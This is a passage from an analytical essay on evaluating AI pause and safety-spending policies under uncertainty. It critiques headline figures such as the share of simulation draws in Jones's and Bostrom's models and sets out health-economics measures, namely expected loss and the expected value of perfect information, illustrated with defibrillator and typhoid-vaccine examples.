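Continuing beats slowing down in states 1 and 3. Slowing down beats halting in states 1 and 2. Halting beats continuing in states 2 and 3. Each policy beats one rival in 67% of draws and loses to the other in 67%, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

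If officials compared two policies and then compared the winner with the third, whichever policy they left for last would always win. Three research teams could each compare one pair and correctly report a result of 67%, but no government could follow all three results. Expected welfare cannot produce such a cycle because it gives each policy a single number. Here slowing down has the highest expected welfare, followed by halting, then continuing.

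The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described such circles in 1959. Their application was to the strength of steel bars, as Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, recount. A bar of type A can be stronger than one of type B more often than not, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. Butler and Pogrebna also give an example with three investment portfolios:

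- Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- Portfolio B always pays $3 million.
- Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three. C beats A five times out of nine, because it wins whenever it pays $5 million and when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million. All three portfolios pay $3 million on average, so the circle gives an investor who cares about the average no reason to prefer one of them. Circles can occur even when the options have equal variances as well as equal averages. *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* (Yakusheva, 2026) examines one such set of three, which Trybula constructed.

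When three quantities vary independently, as the portfolios do, the weakest majority in the circle can be at most 61.8%. Policies in a Monte Carlo study do not vary independently, because the modeler evaluates all of them on the same θ. This raises the limit for three policies to two thirds, which the example with three states reaches. At most two of the three comparisons in the circle can hold in any one draw, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. The limit rises with the number of policies. With ten policies and ten equally likely states, each policy can beat the next, and the last can beat the first, in 90% of draws. Even a very large majority in a two-policy comparison therefore does not establish that the winner is the best policy available.

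*The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) connects these circles with the voting paradox, in which one majority of voters prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. In a Monte Carlo study, the draws take the place of the voters.

Blyth published several paradoxes of this kind in 1972. Butler and Pogrebna agree with him that, despite these paradoxes, it can be reasonable to prefer the option most likely to come out ahead. In their example, a fund manager rewards the broker who picks the portfolio that does best over the following year. In a choice between any two of the portfolios, the broker should therefore pick the one more likely to do better, even though these choices form a circle. Butler and Blavatskyy also conclude that circular choices can be justified.

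The broker's reward depends only on whether his portfolio wins, so finishing far behind is no worse for him than losing narrowly. With an AI pause, the people affected bear the full difference in welfare between the policy their government chose and a better one.

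## How published AI models report their simulations

Jones's 2025 paper on reducing extinction risk from AI reports a share of draws, an average of per-draw optima and a best choice at central values, all from one model. Its policies are amounts of money rather than pauses, but slowing down may be one way to spend the money. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slowing down and investing in safety research as a possible strategy. Lashkari, the economist who discussed the paper at a conference, asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* whether slowing down and investing in safety can be separated, since most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops.

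### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He asks how much spending a similar calculation would justify to reduce a risk from AI that many experts consider at least that high.

In the model, one representative person has an income of 1 per period, a period lasts T years, and the person spends a share x of the income on safety. At the end of the period humanity either goes extinct or survives. Jones looks for the x that maximizes

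u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

The first term is wellbeing from the consumption left over after safety spending. V is the value of the life that remains after the period, β discounts it by 1% a year, and δ(x) is the one-time extinction risk. That risk falls with spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(Tx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove a fraction φ of it, and the rest stays whatever anyone does. Tx is total spending measured in years of GDP, and each year's worth of GDP eliminates a fraction ξ of the removable risk that is still left. (Jones writes the last factor as an exponential, which comes to the same thing.)

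Five of the inputs vary between draws. Jones gives each one a uniform distribution, under which every value in the range is equally likely.

| Input | Central value | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
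| Length of the period, T | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

The 180 comes from dividing the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. Jones scales it down for the years that pass before the danger arrives. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left and a ten-year period, this reduces it to 135, and discounting reduces it further to about 122. He fixes risk aversion at 2. The baseline is purely selfish because it puts no value on future generations.

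At the central values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time. The best level falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%, and to 29.5% if people care about one future generation as large as the present one.

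### Four numbers from the same model

Jones then draws the inputs 10 million times and finds the best x in each draw. Spending nothing is best in 33.1% of draws, and spending at least 1% of GDP is best in 65.1%. The average best share is 8.1%. Any of these three figures or the earlier 15.8% could be the headline result, but each measures something different.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
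| 33.1% | The chance that a planner who learned the true inputs first would spend nothing |
| 65.1% | The chance that such a planner would spend at least 1% of GDP |
| 8.1% | The average amount such a planner would spend |
| 15.8% | What a planner would spend if sure that every input had its central value |

A government deciding on a safety budget hasn't learned the true inputs and can't be sure that they have their central values.

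The 65.1% figure covers a range of policies, those that spend at least 1%, but it also nearly determines how often spending 1% beats spending nothing. Within a draw, each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before it, so welfare rises to a single peak and then falls. Spending 1% therefore beats spending nothing if the peak is at 1% or higher, and loses if the peak is at zero. The share of draws in which 1% beats nothing would be between 65.1% and 66.9%.

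The 8.1% figure has caused more confusion. In a January article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) writes that when Jones ran his 10 million simulations, "optimal spending on AI risk mitigation was slightly more than 8% of GDP". But 8.1% is an average of optimal policies, and no planner in the model would choose it based on this calculation. Lemoine and Rudik reject this kind of average as a guide to climate policy. Jones accurately calls it the average optimal share, and he told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

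### The share with the highest expected welfare

Jones doesn't report the single x that maximizes welfare averaged over the draws, but his formulas are simple enough to compute it by hand.

In any one draw, the best x is the point where the cost of spending slightly more equals the benefit. With risk aversion of 2, the marginal cost is (1 − x)^(−2), which is the same in every draw. The marginal benefit is

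φδ₀βV × T × ln(1/(1 − ξ)) × (1 − ξ)^(Tx)

A planner who doesn't know the inputs should set the marginal cost equal to the average of this expression. Suppose first that T is fixed at ten years. The risk, the removable fraction and the value of life only multiply the rest, so if they vary independently, only their means matter. Their product averages 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 0.61, exactly as at the central values. Averaging the remaining factors over ξ gives about 10.1/(1 + 10x)², and the condition becomes

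(1 − x)^(−2) = 6.17/(1 + 10x)²

Taking square roots gives 1 + 10x = 2.48 × (1 − x), so x is 11.9%.

If T also varies from 5 to 20 years, the average must also cover T, and the optimum for expected welfare is 10.6%. This figure is comparable to Jones's 8.1%, since both use all five distributions. The same method gives about 24% for his simulation with one future generation, where the per-draw optima average 18.4%, and about 27% for the simulation in which the risk ranges up to 10%, where they average 20.7%.

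With T fixed, the whole drop from 15.8% to 11.9% comes from uncertainty about effectiveness, because every other input enters through its mean. In Jones's cases that vary one input at a time, the best share is 7.2% if a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, because spending achieves little, and 12.5% if it removes 80%, because a smaller budget is enough to remove most of that risk. Both are below the 15.8% for a value of 50%, so a planner who isn't sure which case applies should spend less than one who is certain the value is 50%.

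The average of the per-draw optima errs in the other direction, mainly because the best share rises more slowly than the stakes. When the extinction risk doubles from 1% to 2%, every unit of safety is worth twice as much, but the best share rises by less than half, from 15.8% to 23.2%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2% and the other inputs have their central values. The best shares for these two risks are 8.3% and 23.2%, which average about 15.8%. But the expected-welfare optimum is 18.2%, the best share for the mean risk of 1.25%. Averaging the optima weights the two cases equally, although four times as much is at stake when the risk is 2%.

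A third of the draws can favor spending nothing on safety while the expected-welfare optimum is more than a tenth of GDP, because the possible gains from spending are much larger than the possible losses. In Jones's units, where one period's consumption is 1, a budget of 10.6% loses at most 0.12 in draws where safety spending is useless and gains about 4 in the most favorable draws.

The table shows how much a government would lose by adopting the wrong figure. It gives the increase in expected welfare over spending nothing, as a percentage of the largest increase available, when all five inputs vary.

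| Yearly spending | Origin of the figure | Part of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The minimum in Jones's headline claim | 26% |
| 8.1% | Average of the per-draw optima | 97% |
| 10.6% | Expected-welfare optimum | 100% |
| 15.8% | Optimum at the central values | 90% |

In this model, Gilson's misreading would do little harm. Welfare changes slowly around its peak, so a budget that is off by a quarter loses only 3% of the gain. The 1% minimum is a poorer guide, even though spending at least 1% is best in 65.1% of draws. A reader who concluded from that share that 1% was a sensible budget would give up about three quarters of the gain.

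### A problem with the units

All of these percentages depend on the model as presented in the 2025 drafts, which appear to mix two units of time. Income is 1 per period, so one year's GDP is 1/T, as a footnote in Jones's March draft confirms. But the value of life, 180, is measured in years of consumption, so with a ten-year period it should be 18. Leaving it at 180 makes survival ten times as valuable, relative to the cost of safety, as Jones's inputs imply.

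At the central values, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. It cuts the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of consumption if remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as equal, so the spending costs more than it is worth. Jones's August slides describe the baseline as one in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. By the same arithmetic, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of GDP.

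Income of 1 in the model could also mean a single year's GDP, out of which society makes a single payment. The value of life is then in the right units, but T no longer belongs in the exponent of the risk formula, because society isn't spending for T years. At the central values, the first dollar spent buys about 42 cents' worth of safety under this reading, and the best budget is still zero.

Jones handles the units correctly in the paper's introduction by spreading the value of the lives over the years of spending. Avoiding a 1% mortality risk, Jones reasons, is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP, and if the risk arrives within two decades, investing about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. At the central values, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. Spreading the value over ten years in the same way gives a ceiling of about 6% of GDP a year, even if the money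 worked perfectly. The model's 15.8% is well above that ceiling.

With T fixed at ten years, putting the value of life in the same units as the costs raises the share of draws in which spending nothing is best from a third to about 82%. The spending level that maximizes expected welfare in the selfish baseline falls to zero, and it stays at zero if T varies.

Spending can still be justified if the risk is higher or if we give some weight to future people. With the other parameters at their central values, spending becomes worthwhile once the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the best share is about 8% of GDP. With T at ten years, the share that maximizes expected welfare is about 6% if the risk ranges from 0% to 10%, and about 4% if the risk keeps its original range but one future generation is included. Jones ends his August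 slides by calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. With consistent units, that spending is justified at a risk of 5% but not at his baseline of 1%.

The January and March drafts and the August slides share this setup, and Gilson's article repeats the 8% figure. Lashkari doesn't mention the units in his discussion. He restates the baseline result as about 16% of $86,000 per person and puts question marks beside the assumed effectiveness of spending. He also raises ambiguity aversion, where a planner who can't settle on one probability of catastrophe chooses the action that does best under the worst plausible one. He points out that society will learn about the danger while it is adopting AI, which a model with a single decision leaves out.

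### "Most of the scenarios"

Most readers will see Jones's result described in words rather than as a percentage. In the abstract of the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that "it is optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios considered. By March, he had weakened this to spending that "can be justified" for most of the scenarios and parameter combinations. He kept the March wording in the abstract of the published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025).

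"Most" is correct for the published simulation, where the share of draws is 65.1%, though it leaves out the number. But the word can refer to either the dozen cases that Jones picked by hand, where the best spending share is never below 5.9%, or the 10 million draws, a third of which favor spending nothing. A DT Next article refers to "almost every scenario Jones looked at", which fits the hand-picked cases but not the draws.

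If the units were consistent, the phrase would be wrong for the selfish simulation, because most draws would favor no spending. With a risk of up to 10%, a positive budget would still have the highest expected welfare. Readers could not infer either fact from the word "most".

### Bostrom's grids of pauses

No published paper appears to report the percentage of parameter draws in which an AI pause is optimal. The closest equivalent is a grid, where the author picks several values for each of two inputs, computes the best pause for every combination, and describes the pattern.

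*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) has the most extensive grids. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could hold death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once therefore increases expected lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

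Launching later may still be better, because safety research lowers the risk while people wait. In the simplest version, Bostrom's best delay is

t\* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Waiting costs lives at the rate m₀, so the best delay ends when a further year of safety work saves fewer expected life-years than ordinary deaths take away.

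Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion. In a later version, safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. He concludes that "for many parameter settings" the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

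Each cell in the tables is a parameter setting, and nobody has said how likely each one is. Bostrom includes some values that he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme to show the full range of possibilities. That is a good reason to include them, but it makes a count of cells nearly meaningless as evidence. His levels of initial risk are 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and adding columns for 2%, 3% and 10% would increase the fraction of cells that favor launching immediately. He also gives no probabilities for medical progress without AGI. One table has death rates collapsing just as AGI becomes available and another has them doubling, so a reader can't combine the two into a single recommendation.

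In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom draws an overall verdict from the table cells, reporting that the conclusions vary with the parameters but that "overall they tend to point in favor of early launch". This may be a fair description of the tables, but using it to decide what to do requires probabilities for the parameter values, which are missing.

If Bostrom's seven risk levels are equally likely and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, his formula gives a best delay of zero at 1% and 5%, eight months at 20%, 9.4 years at 50%, and between 13.8 and 15.9 years at the three highest levels. Launching at once is best at two of the seven levels, more than any other single delay, and gives people 700 more years of life in expectation. Expected lifespan depends on the initial risk only through its mean, which is 50%, so waiting 9.4 years maximizes expected welfare, giving people about 910 more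 years. The average of the seven best delays is 7.9 years. As in Jones's model, this average is too low but the loss from using it is small, about three years of life out of 910.

The 9.4-year delay results mostly from a mean risk of 50%, which is very high, so it is not a forecast or a recommendation. With a mean risk of 5%, the same formula gives no delay.

In one section, Bostrom computes a policy that a government could adopt without knowing the initial risk, giving the seven possible levels equal probability. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another 20%, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Bostrom solves for the rule for when to launch, given the test results so far, that maximizes expected utility. In most of his scenarios, the rule leads to a short delay, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a longer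 wait if it keeps failing.

Bostrom reports the expected delay separately for each true risk level, so these results look like the earlier grids, but every column comes from a single policy, whereas each cell in the earlier grids has its own. He warns readers against comparing the two, because the decision-maker in the earlier model knew how risky the system was. To measure what the tests add, he compares the policy with tests to the best policy for someone who is equally unsure which of the seven risk levels is true but has no tests. Testing raises expected utility, in some scenarios by bringing the launch forward and in others by lowering the risk at launch.

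### A small grid with unequal stakes

The online post that extended Jones's earlier model to pauses also presents its results as a grid. The coding error was in its table of best pause lengths. In the original table, the best pause was longer than zero only where safety research lowered the risk quickly and either wellbeing leveled off slowly or the discount rate was low.

Another table in the post, which the error did not affect, covers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. The pause lowers welfare in most cases. It raises welfare only if wellbeing levels off slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. But the largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%. If those sizes were typical, the pause would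 need to raise welfare in only about 11% of equally likely cases to raise it on average.

That calculation treats a percentage point of welfare as equal in every cell. But the cells differ in how quickly wellbeing levels off and in their discount rates, so their percentages are on different scales. A modeler would have to convert them to a common scale before averaging.

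## Expected loss and the value of information: the measures health economists adopted

Health economists met the same conflict in the 1990s, when they started using Monte Carlo simulation to compare medical treatments. A health service has to choose a treatment before it knows exactly how much health a new drug will add or what it will cost. Health economists first plotted the share of simulations that each treatment wins. Some economists who popularized that graph later warned against using it to choose treatments, and the field developed measures that also count how much each treatment wins or loses by.

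### Net benefit and the acceptability curve

A simulated treatment has a cost and a health effect in every draw. *Net benefit* puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = λ × health effect − cost

λ (lambda) is the most the health service will pay for one unit of health, such as an extra year of life. Net benefit does the job that welfare, W, does in the AI models.

*Thinking outside the box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) uses a Canadian trial of an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks a dangerously fast heartbeat back to normal. Patients with the device lived an estimated 0.23 years longer than patients on a drug and cost C$49,115 more to treat. If a year of life is worth C$100,000, the extra survival is worth C$23,000, so the device's net benefit is C$26,115 lower than the drug's. If a year is worth C$300,000, the device's net benefit is C$19,885 higher.

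Economists had usually reported the ratio of extra cost to extra health (here C$213,543 per year of life) with a confidence interval around it. The ratio is unstable when a treatment may have no effect, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge positive or negative result. Two treatments with the same ratio can also call for opposite decisions. *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) compares a treatment that adds 10 units of health for an extra €200,000 with one that saves €200,000 but loses 10 units. Both ratios are €20,000 per unit. If a unit is worth €30,000, the health service should adopt the first treatment and reject the second.

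Ben van Hout, Maiwenn Al, Gilad Gordon and Frans Rutten avoided the ratio in 1994 by using the *acceptability curve* (Office of Health Economics, *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve*, 2019). At each value of λ, the curve gives the share of draws in which a treatment has the highest net benefit.

In *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues (2006) draw such a curve for a trial that compared drugs that slow the heart with drugs that restore its rhythm in 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Instead of using draws, the economists resampled the trial's data 10,000 times. Slowing the heart was cheaper in every resample, so its curve starts at 100% when λ is zero. The curve falls to 99.94% at $50,000 per year of life and levels off at 98.3% as λ rises, because patients on those drugs did not live as long in the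 remaining resamples. Even with this lopsided result, the economists warn that the curve describes uncertainty and that, in general, nobody should use it to decide whether to adopt a treatment.

Among published studies that measure health in quality-adjusted life years, the share that included an acceptability curve rose from 2.1% in 2001 to 32.6% in 2006, according to *The adoption of cost-effectiveness acceptability curves in cost-utility analyses* (Meckley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2010).

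### Claxton's argument for the mean

In 1999 Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. He opposed the practice of adopting a new treatment only after a trial finds a statistically significant difference.

The defibrillator's gain in survival was not statistically significant, because the confidence interval ran from 0.12 years lost to 0.57 years gained. If a year of life is worth C$300,000, a health service that waits for significance keeps the drug and gives up an expected C$19,885 per patient. Keeping the drug is also a choice, and it rests on the same thin evidence. *Economic evaluation* (2022), a guide for readers of such studies, adds that failing to decide leads to losses in health and money. In Claxton's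 view, uncertainty is relevant to the separate decision of whether to pay for more evidence.

An official who would support an AI pause only if it won 95% of draws would be making the mistake Claxton described, treating continuing like the established drug. In the example where pausing averages 97 and continuing averages 95, pausing wins only 20% of draws, so she would choose continuing despite its lower average.

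Bilcke and Beutels list the assumptions behind the rule: the decision-maker is neutral about risk, can reverse the decision at no cost, and doesn't lose the chance to gather evidence by deciding. Reversibility is the hardest assumption to accept for advanced AI, because a government can lift a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. The share of draws is still no better as a guide, but a study should include waiting for evidence among its policies so that the average counts the value of keeping the option open.

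Risk aversion is easier to include. The AI models already have some of it, because wellbeing in them levels off as consumption rises. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* (2025) proposes also subtracting a treatment's average shortfall against the standard treatment from its expected advantage. In the example above, pausing has an expected advantage of 2 over continuing and an average shortfall of 1.6, so it passes this stricter test by 0.4.

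### The acceptability frontier

Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed a graph called the *acceptability frontier*, which follows Claxton's rule. At each value of λ, the economist finds the treatment with the highest expected net benefit and plots only that treatment's share of draws, which is how often it would turn out to be the best choice. The share does not affect which treatment is chosen.

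Bilcke and Beutels's main example, a vaccine study, shows how different the frontier and the curves can look. The study compared four strategies against typhoid in Nepal: no vaccination, routine vaccination of young children, and routine vaccination plus a one-time campaign for children up to age 5 or up to age 15. It had 24 uncertain inputs and 2,000 draws, and it measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years lost to death and illness.

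On average, no vaccination is best if Nepal would pay less than $223 to avert a DALY. The campaign up to age 5 is best between $223 and $277, and the campaign up to age 15 is best above $277. But at $250, the campaign up to age 5 is best in only 7.25% of draws, while no vaccination is best in 70.6%. Someone who chose the option with the highest acceptability curve would reject vaccination until Nepal would pay about $700 per DALY averted, and would never choose the campaign up to age 5.

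An economist who tries too few values of λ can easily miss part of the frontier. When Bilcke and Beutels redrew the Nepal graph with points $100 apart, the campaign up to age 5 no longer appeared on it, because no point fell between $223 and $277.

### Correlation between the options

In *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*, Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008) looked for the conditions that produce such results. They built a template to reproduce an earlier comparison of several treatments, assuming that costs and effects follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities). They then varied the spread of the treatments' results and the correlation between them. They found that the best treatment on average could fail to have the highest share of draws at any value of λ, and that a treatment that was never the best on average could have the highest share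 at some values.

Changing only the correlation between policies' outcomes can change how often each policy is best. Suppose slowing AI development always yields a welfare of 0, while continuing and halting each follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the outcomes of continuing and halting are perfectly negatively correlated, slowing down is best in 8% of draws and the other two are each best in 46%. If they are perfectly positively correlated, slowing down is best in 54%. Each policy's mean and spread are the same in both cases, and slowing down has the highest expected welfare in both.

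Barton and colleagues found that the standard scatter plot of costs and effects looks the same whatever the correlation, so readers can't detect the problem from it. Readers also couldn't detect it in a study of AI policies that gave only a mean and a range for each policy.

Their normal distributions are also a counterexample to a common claim. Bilcke and Beutels write that the highest curve identifies the best treatment if outcomes are symmetrically distributed, which is true with two options but not always with more. The slowing-down example is also symmetric, and the policy with the highest mean is best in only 8% of draws.

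Near-identical treatments split the draws they win between them, as near-identical pauses do. O'Mahony and van Rosmalen (2011) object that the curves cannot be an objective measure of uncertainty, because they depend on how many alternatives the economist compares, and the number of possible treatments is often practically unlimited.

One suggested fix is to publish each treatment's probability of ranking first, second, third and so on, as *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* (Epstein, 2019) does. Readers would then notice a compromise policy that comes second in every draw, because it would have a 100% chance of ranking second. But ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a policy that always comes second could be nearly as good as the best one or disastrously worse.

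### Expected loss

The measure that replaced the share in much of this literature starts from the same table of draws and policies. In each row, the modeler finds the highest welfare and subtracts each policy's welfare from it. The difference is the policy's loss in that draw, and it is zero for the policy that wins. Averaging a policy's losses over all the draws gives its *expected loss*, which decision theorists also call expected regret:

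expected loss of a = E[max W(·, θ) − W(a, θ)]

max W(·, θ) is the welfare of whichever policy is best in draw θ. The example with averages of 97 and 95 has two kinds of draws.

| | 80% of draws | Other 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of the best policy | 99 | 97 | 98.6 |
| Loss from pausing | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Loss from continuing | 0 | 18 | 3.6 |

Pausing wins only 20% of the draws and still has the smaller expected loss.

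The policy with the smallest expected loss is always the one with the highest expected welfare. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

expected loss of a = E[max W(·, θ)] − E[W(a, θ)]

The first term, the average of the best welfare in each row, is 98.6 for every policy. Only the second term, the policy's expected welfare, varies, and it is subtracted. The gap between two policies is therefore the same size on both measures (97 − 95 equals 3.6 − 1.6), and the policy with higher expected welfare always has lower expected loss. Both measures thus rank the policies in the same order. The proof requires only that the averages exist, so it holds regardless of symmetry, correlation or the number of policies.

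The share of draws is still inside the calculation, because

expected loss = (1 − share of draws) × average loss in the draws the policy doesn't win

For pausing this is 80% × 2, and for continuing it is 20% × 18.

Bilcke and Beutels give an example with four draws, small enough to check by hand. They compare two new treatments, A and B, with a baseline, the existing treatment E. Net benefits are in euros.

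| Draw | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −38,400 | −38,500 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,950 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 0 | 2,300 | 36,200 |
| 4 | 0 | 28,200 | 1,700 |
| Average | 0 | −1,488 | 325 |
| Expected loss | 16,588 | 18,075 | 16,263 |

A is best in two of the four draws, but in one of them by only €50. B is best in only one draw but has the highest average. When B isn't best, it falls short of the best option by €21,683 on average, compared with €36,150 for A. A health service that chose the option that is best in the most draws would pick A, the worst of the three, behind even the treatment it already has.

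The typhoid study has the same pattern on a national scale. These are the figures at $250 per DALY, for the whole target population over 30 years.

| Strategy | Share of draws | Average loss when not best | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 70.6% | $58.2 million | $17.1 million |
| Routine only | 0.2% | $18.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Routine and campaign to age 5 | 7.25% | $15.8 million | $14.6 million |
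| Routine and campaign to age 15 | 21.95% | $19.9 million | $15.5 million |

Choosing not to vaccinate is rarely wrong, but the loss is very large when it is. Choosing the strategy that is best in the largest share of simulations would cost Nepal about $2.5 million in expected net benefit. Unlike the curve and the frontier, the table also shows that the campaign up to age 15 is less than $1 million behind the best strategy. Nepal could reasonably prefer that campaign if it were easier to run.

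Expected loss is more reliable than the share when the list of policies changes. Adding a policy raises the best achievable welfare in the simulations where it does best. This adds the same amount to every existing policy's expected loss, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. Splitting a halt into 12-month and 13-month versions barely changes the expected losses. When AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, slowing down has an expected loss of 7, compared with 15 for both continuing and halting.

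### The value of perfect information

Expected loss also puts a price on learning more. Suppose a government could find out the true θ before choosing. It would pick the best policy in whichever draw turned out to be true, and its average welfare would be E[max W], or 98.6 in the example. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is pick the policy with the highest average, which gives max E[W], or 97. The difference is the *expected value of perfect information*:

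EVPI = E[max W] − max E[W] = 98.6 − 97 = 1.6

This is the expected loss of pausing, the better policy. EVPI always equals the expected loss of the policy with the highest expected welfare, because both are E[max W] minus that policy's expected welfare. EVPI is never negative, and it is zero only if one policy is at least as good as all the others in every draw with nonzero probability.

A government that would otherwise continue has an expected loss of 3.6, but research is worth less than that to it. It can gain 2 of the 3.6 by switching to a pause today, without any research, and only the other 1.6 depends on learning something.

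The researchers' survey answers give a rough range for EVPI in Jones's singularity case. Staying away from AI is the better policy there, so its expected loss is the EVPI. Staying away loses welfare in at most 59% of the draws, and the loss is at most 7.1% of U₁ (welfare if society adopts AI and survives), so EVPI is below 4.2% of U₁. In at least half of the draws, the risk is 5% or lower and staying away loses at least 2.1% of U₁, so EVPI is at least 1% of U₁. Adopting AI without learning the risk has an expected loss 9.1% of U₁ higher than staying away. Perfect information would therefore raise expected welfare in this model, but by less than choosing now to stay away instead of adopting.

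Barton and colleagues' third result is that EVPI can rise while the probability of choosing the wrong treatment falls. For example, a treatment might cost $20,000 and add one healthy year on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If a healthy year is valued at $40,000, adopting the treatment is the better choice on average but has a 31% chance of being wrong, and EVPI is about $7,900 per patient. At $80,000, the chance of being wrong falls to 23%, but EVPI rises to about $10,500 because the remaining mistakes cost more when each healthy year is worth twice as much.

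The same thing can happen with a pause. Suppose the delay lowers welfare by 3 units instead of 2 in the draws where AI is fairly safe, and those draws make up 70% instead of 80%. Pausing is still the better policy and is wrong less often, but EVPI rises from 1.6 to 2.1. A rising share of draws favoring the recommended policy therefore doesn't mean that research has become less useful.

### Which uncertainties are worth resolving

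Nobody gets perfect information about everything, so health economists also compute the value of learning one input while the rest stay uncertain. In the typhoid study at $250 per DALY, EVPI for all 24 inputs is $14.6 million. Learning just the probability that a typhoid patient needs a hospital bed is worth up to $10 million. If Nepal would pay only $50 per DALY, learning that probability is worth $14,815, and learning any one of the other 23 inputs is worth nothing because not vaccinating would remain the best choice whatever that input's value.

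These values often differ from what one would guess from how alarming each input seems. In the earlier illustration, AI brings either slow or fast growth and a 2% or 10% extinction risk, all four combinations are equally likely, and pausing yields 95. Continuing has the higher average and is the wrong choice only if growth is slow and the risk is high, when it yields 90. Learning both inputs is therefore worth 5 units in a quarter of the draws, or 1.25 on average. Learning the risk alone is worth nothing, because continuing averages 108 even if the risk is 10%. Learning growth alone is worth 0.5, because continuing averages 94 if growth is slow, and the government would then pause. The numbers are invented, but a modeler can do the same calculation with real draws and can find that the extinction risk matters only in combination with another input.

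Real studies also give imperfect answers, so the *expected value of sample information* is the gain from a particular study, given its error rate. Subtracting the study's cost gives its net benefit. For the choice between continuing, slowing down and halting, perfect knowledge of whether AI is dangerous is worth 7 units. A safety test that is right 90% of the time is worth 4, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.4.

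EVPI is an upper limit on all of these. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016) describes an EVPI above the cost of research as a necessary but not sufficient condition for doing it. If a pause costs more than the EVPI, the evidence it gathers can't justify it alone, but the safety work done in the meantime may still make it worthwhile.

### Expected loss curves

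Bilcke and Beutels trace expected loss curves to a 2008 proposal. Alarid-Escudero, Enns and colleagues argued for them again in *"Time Traveling Is Just Too Dangerous" but Some Methods Are Worth Revisiting* (2019), using a comparison of six ways to test and treat patients with mild cognitive impairment. The graph plots each treatment's expected loss against λ. At each λ, the lowest line marks the best treatment, its height is the EVPI, and the distance up to the next line is the extra expected loss from choosing the runner-up.

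An AI study could put any contested value on the horizontal axis. In the 97/95 example, the value most open to dispute is the welfare of continuing in the 20% of draws where extinction risk is high.

| Welfare of continuing in those draws | Share favoring pause | Expected loss, pausing | Expected loss, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 20% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 85 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 89 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
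| 95 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

An acceptability curve for these cases would be two flat lines, at 20% and 80%. The loss lines cross at 89, where the recommendation changes.

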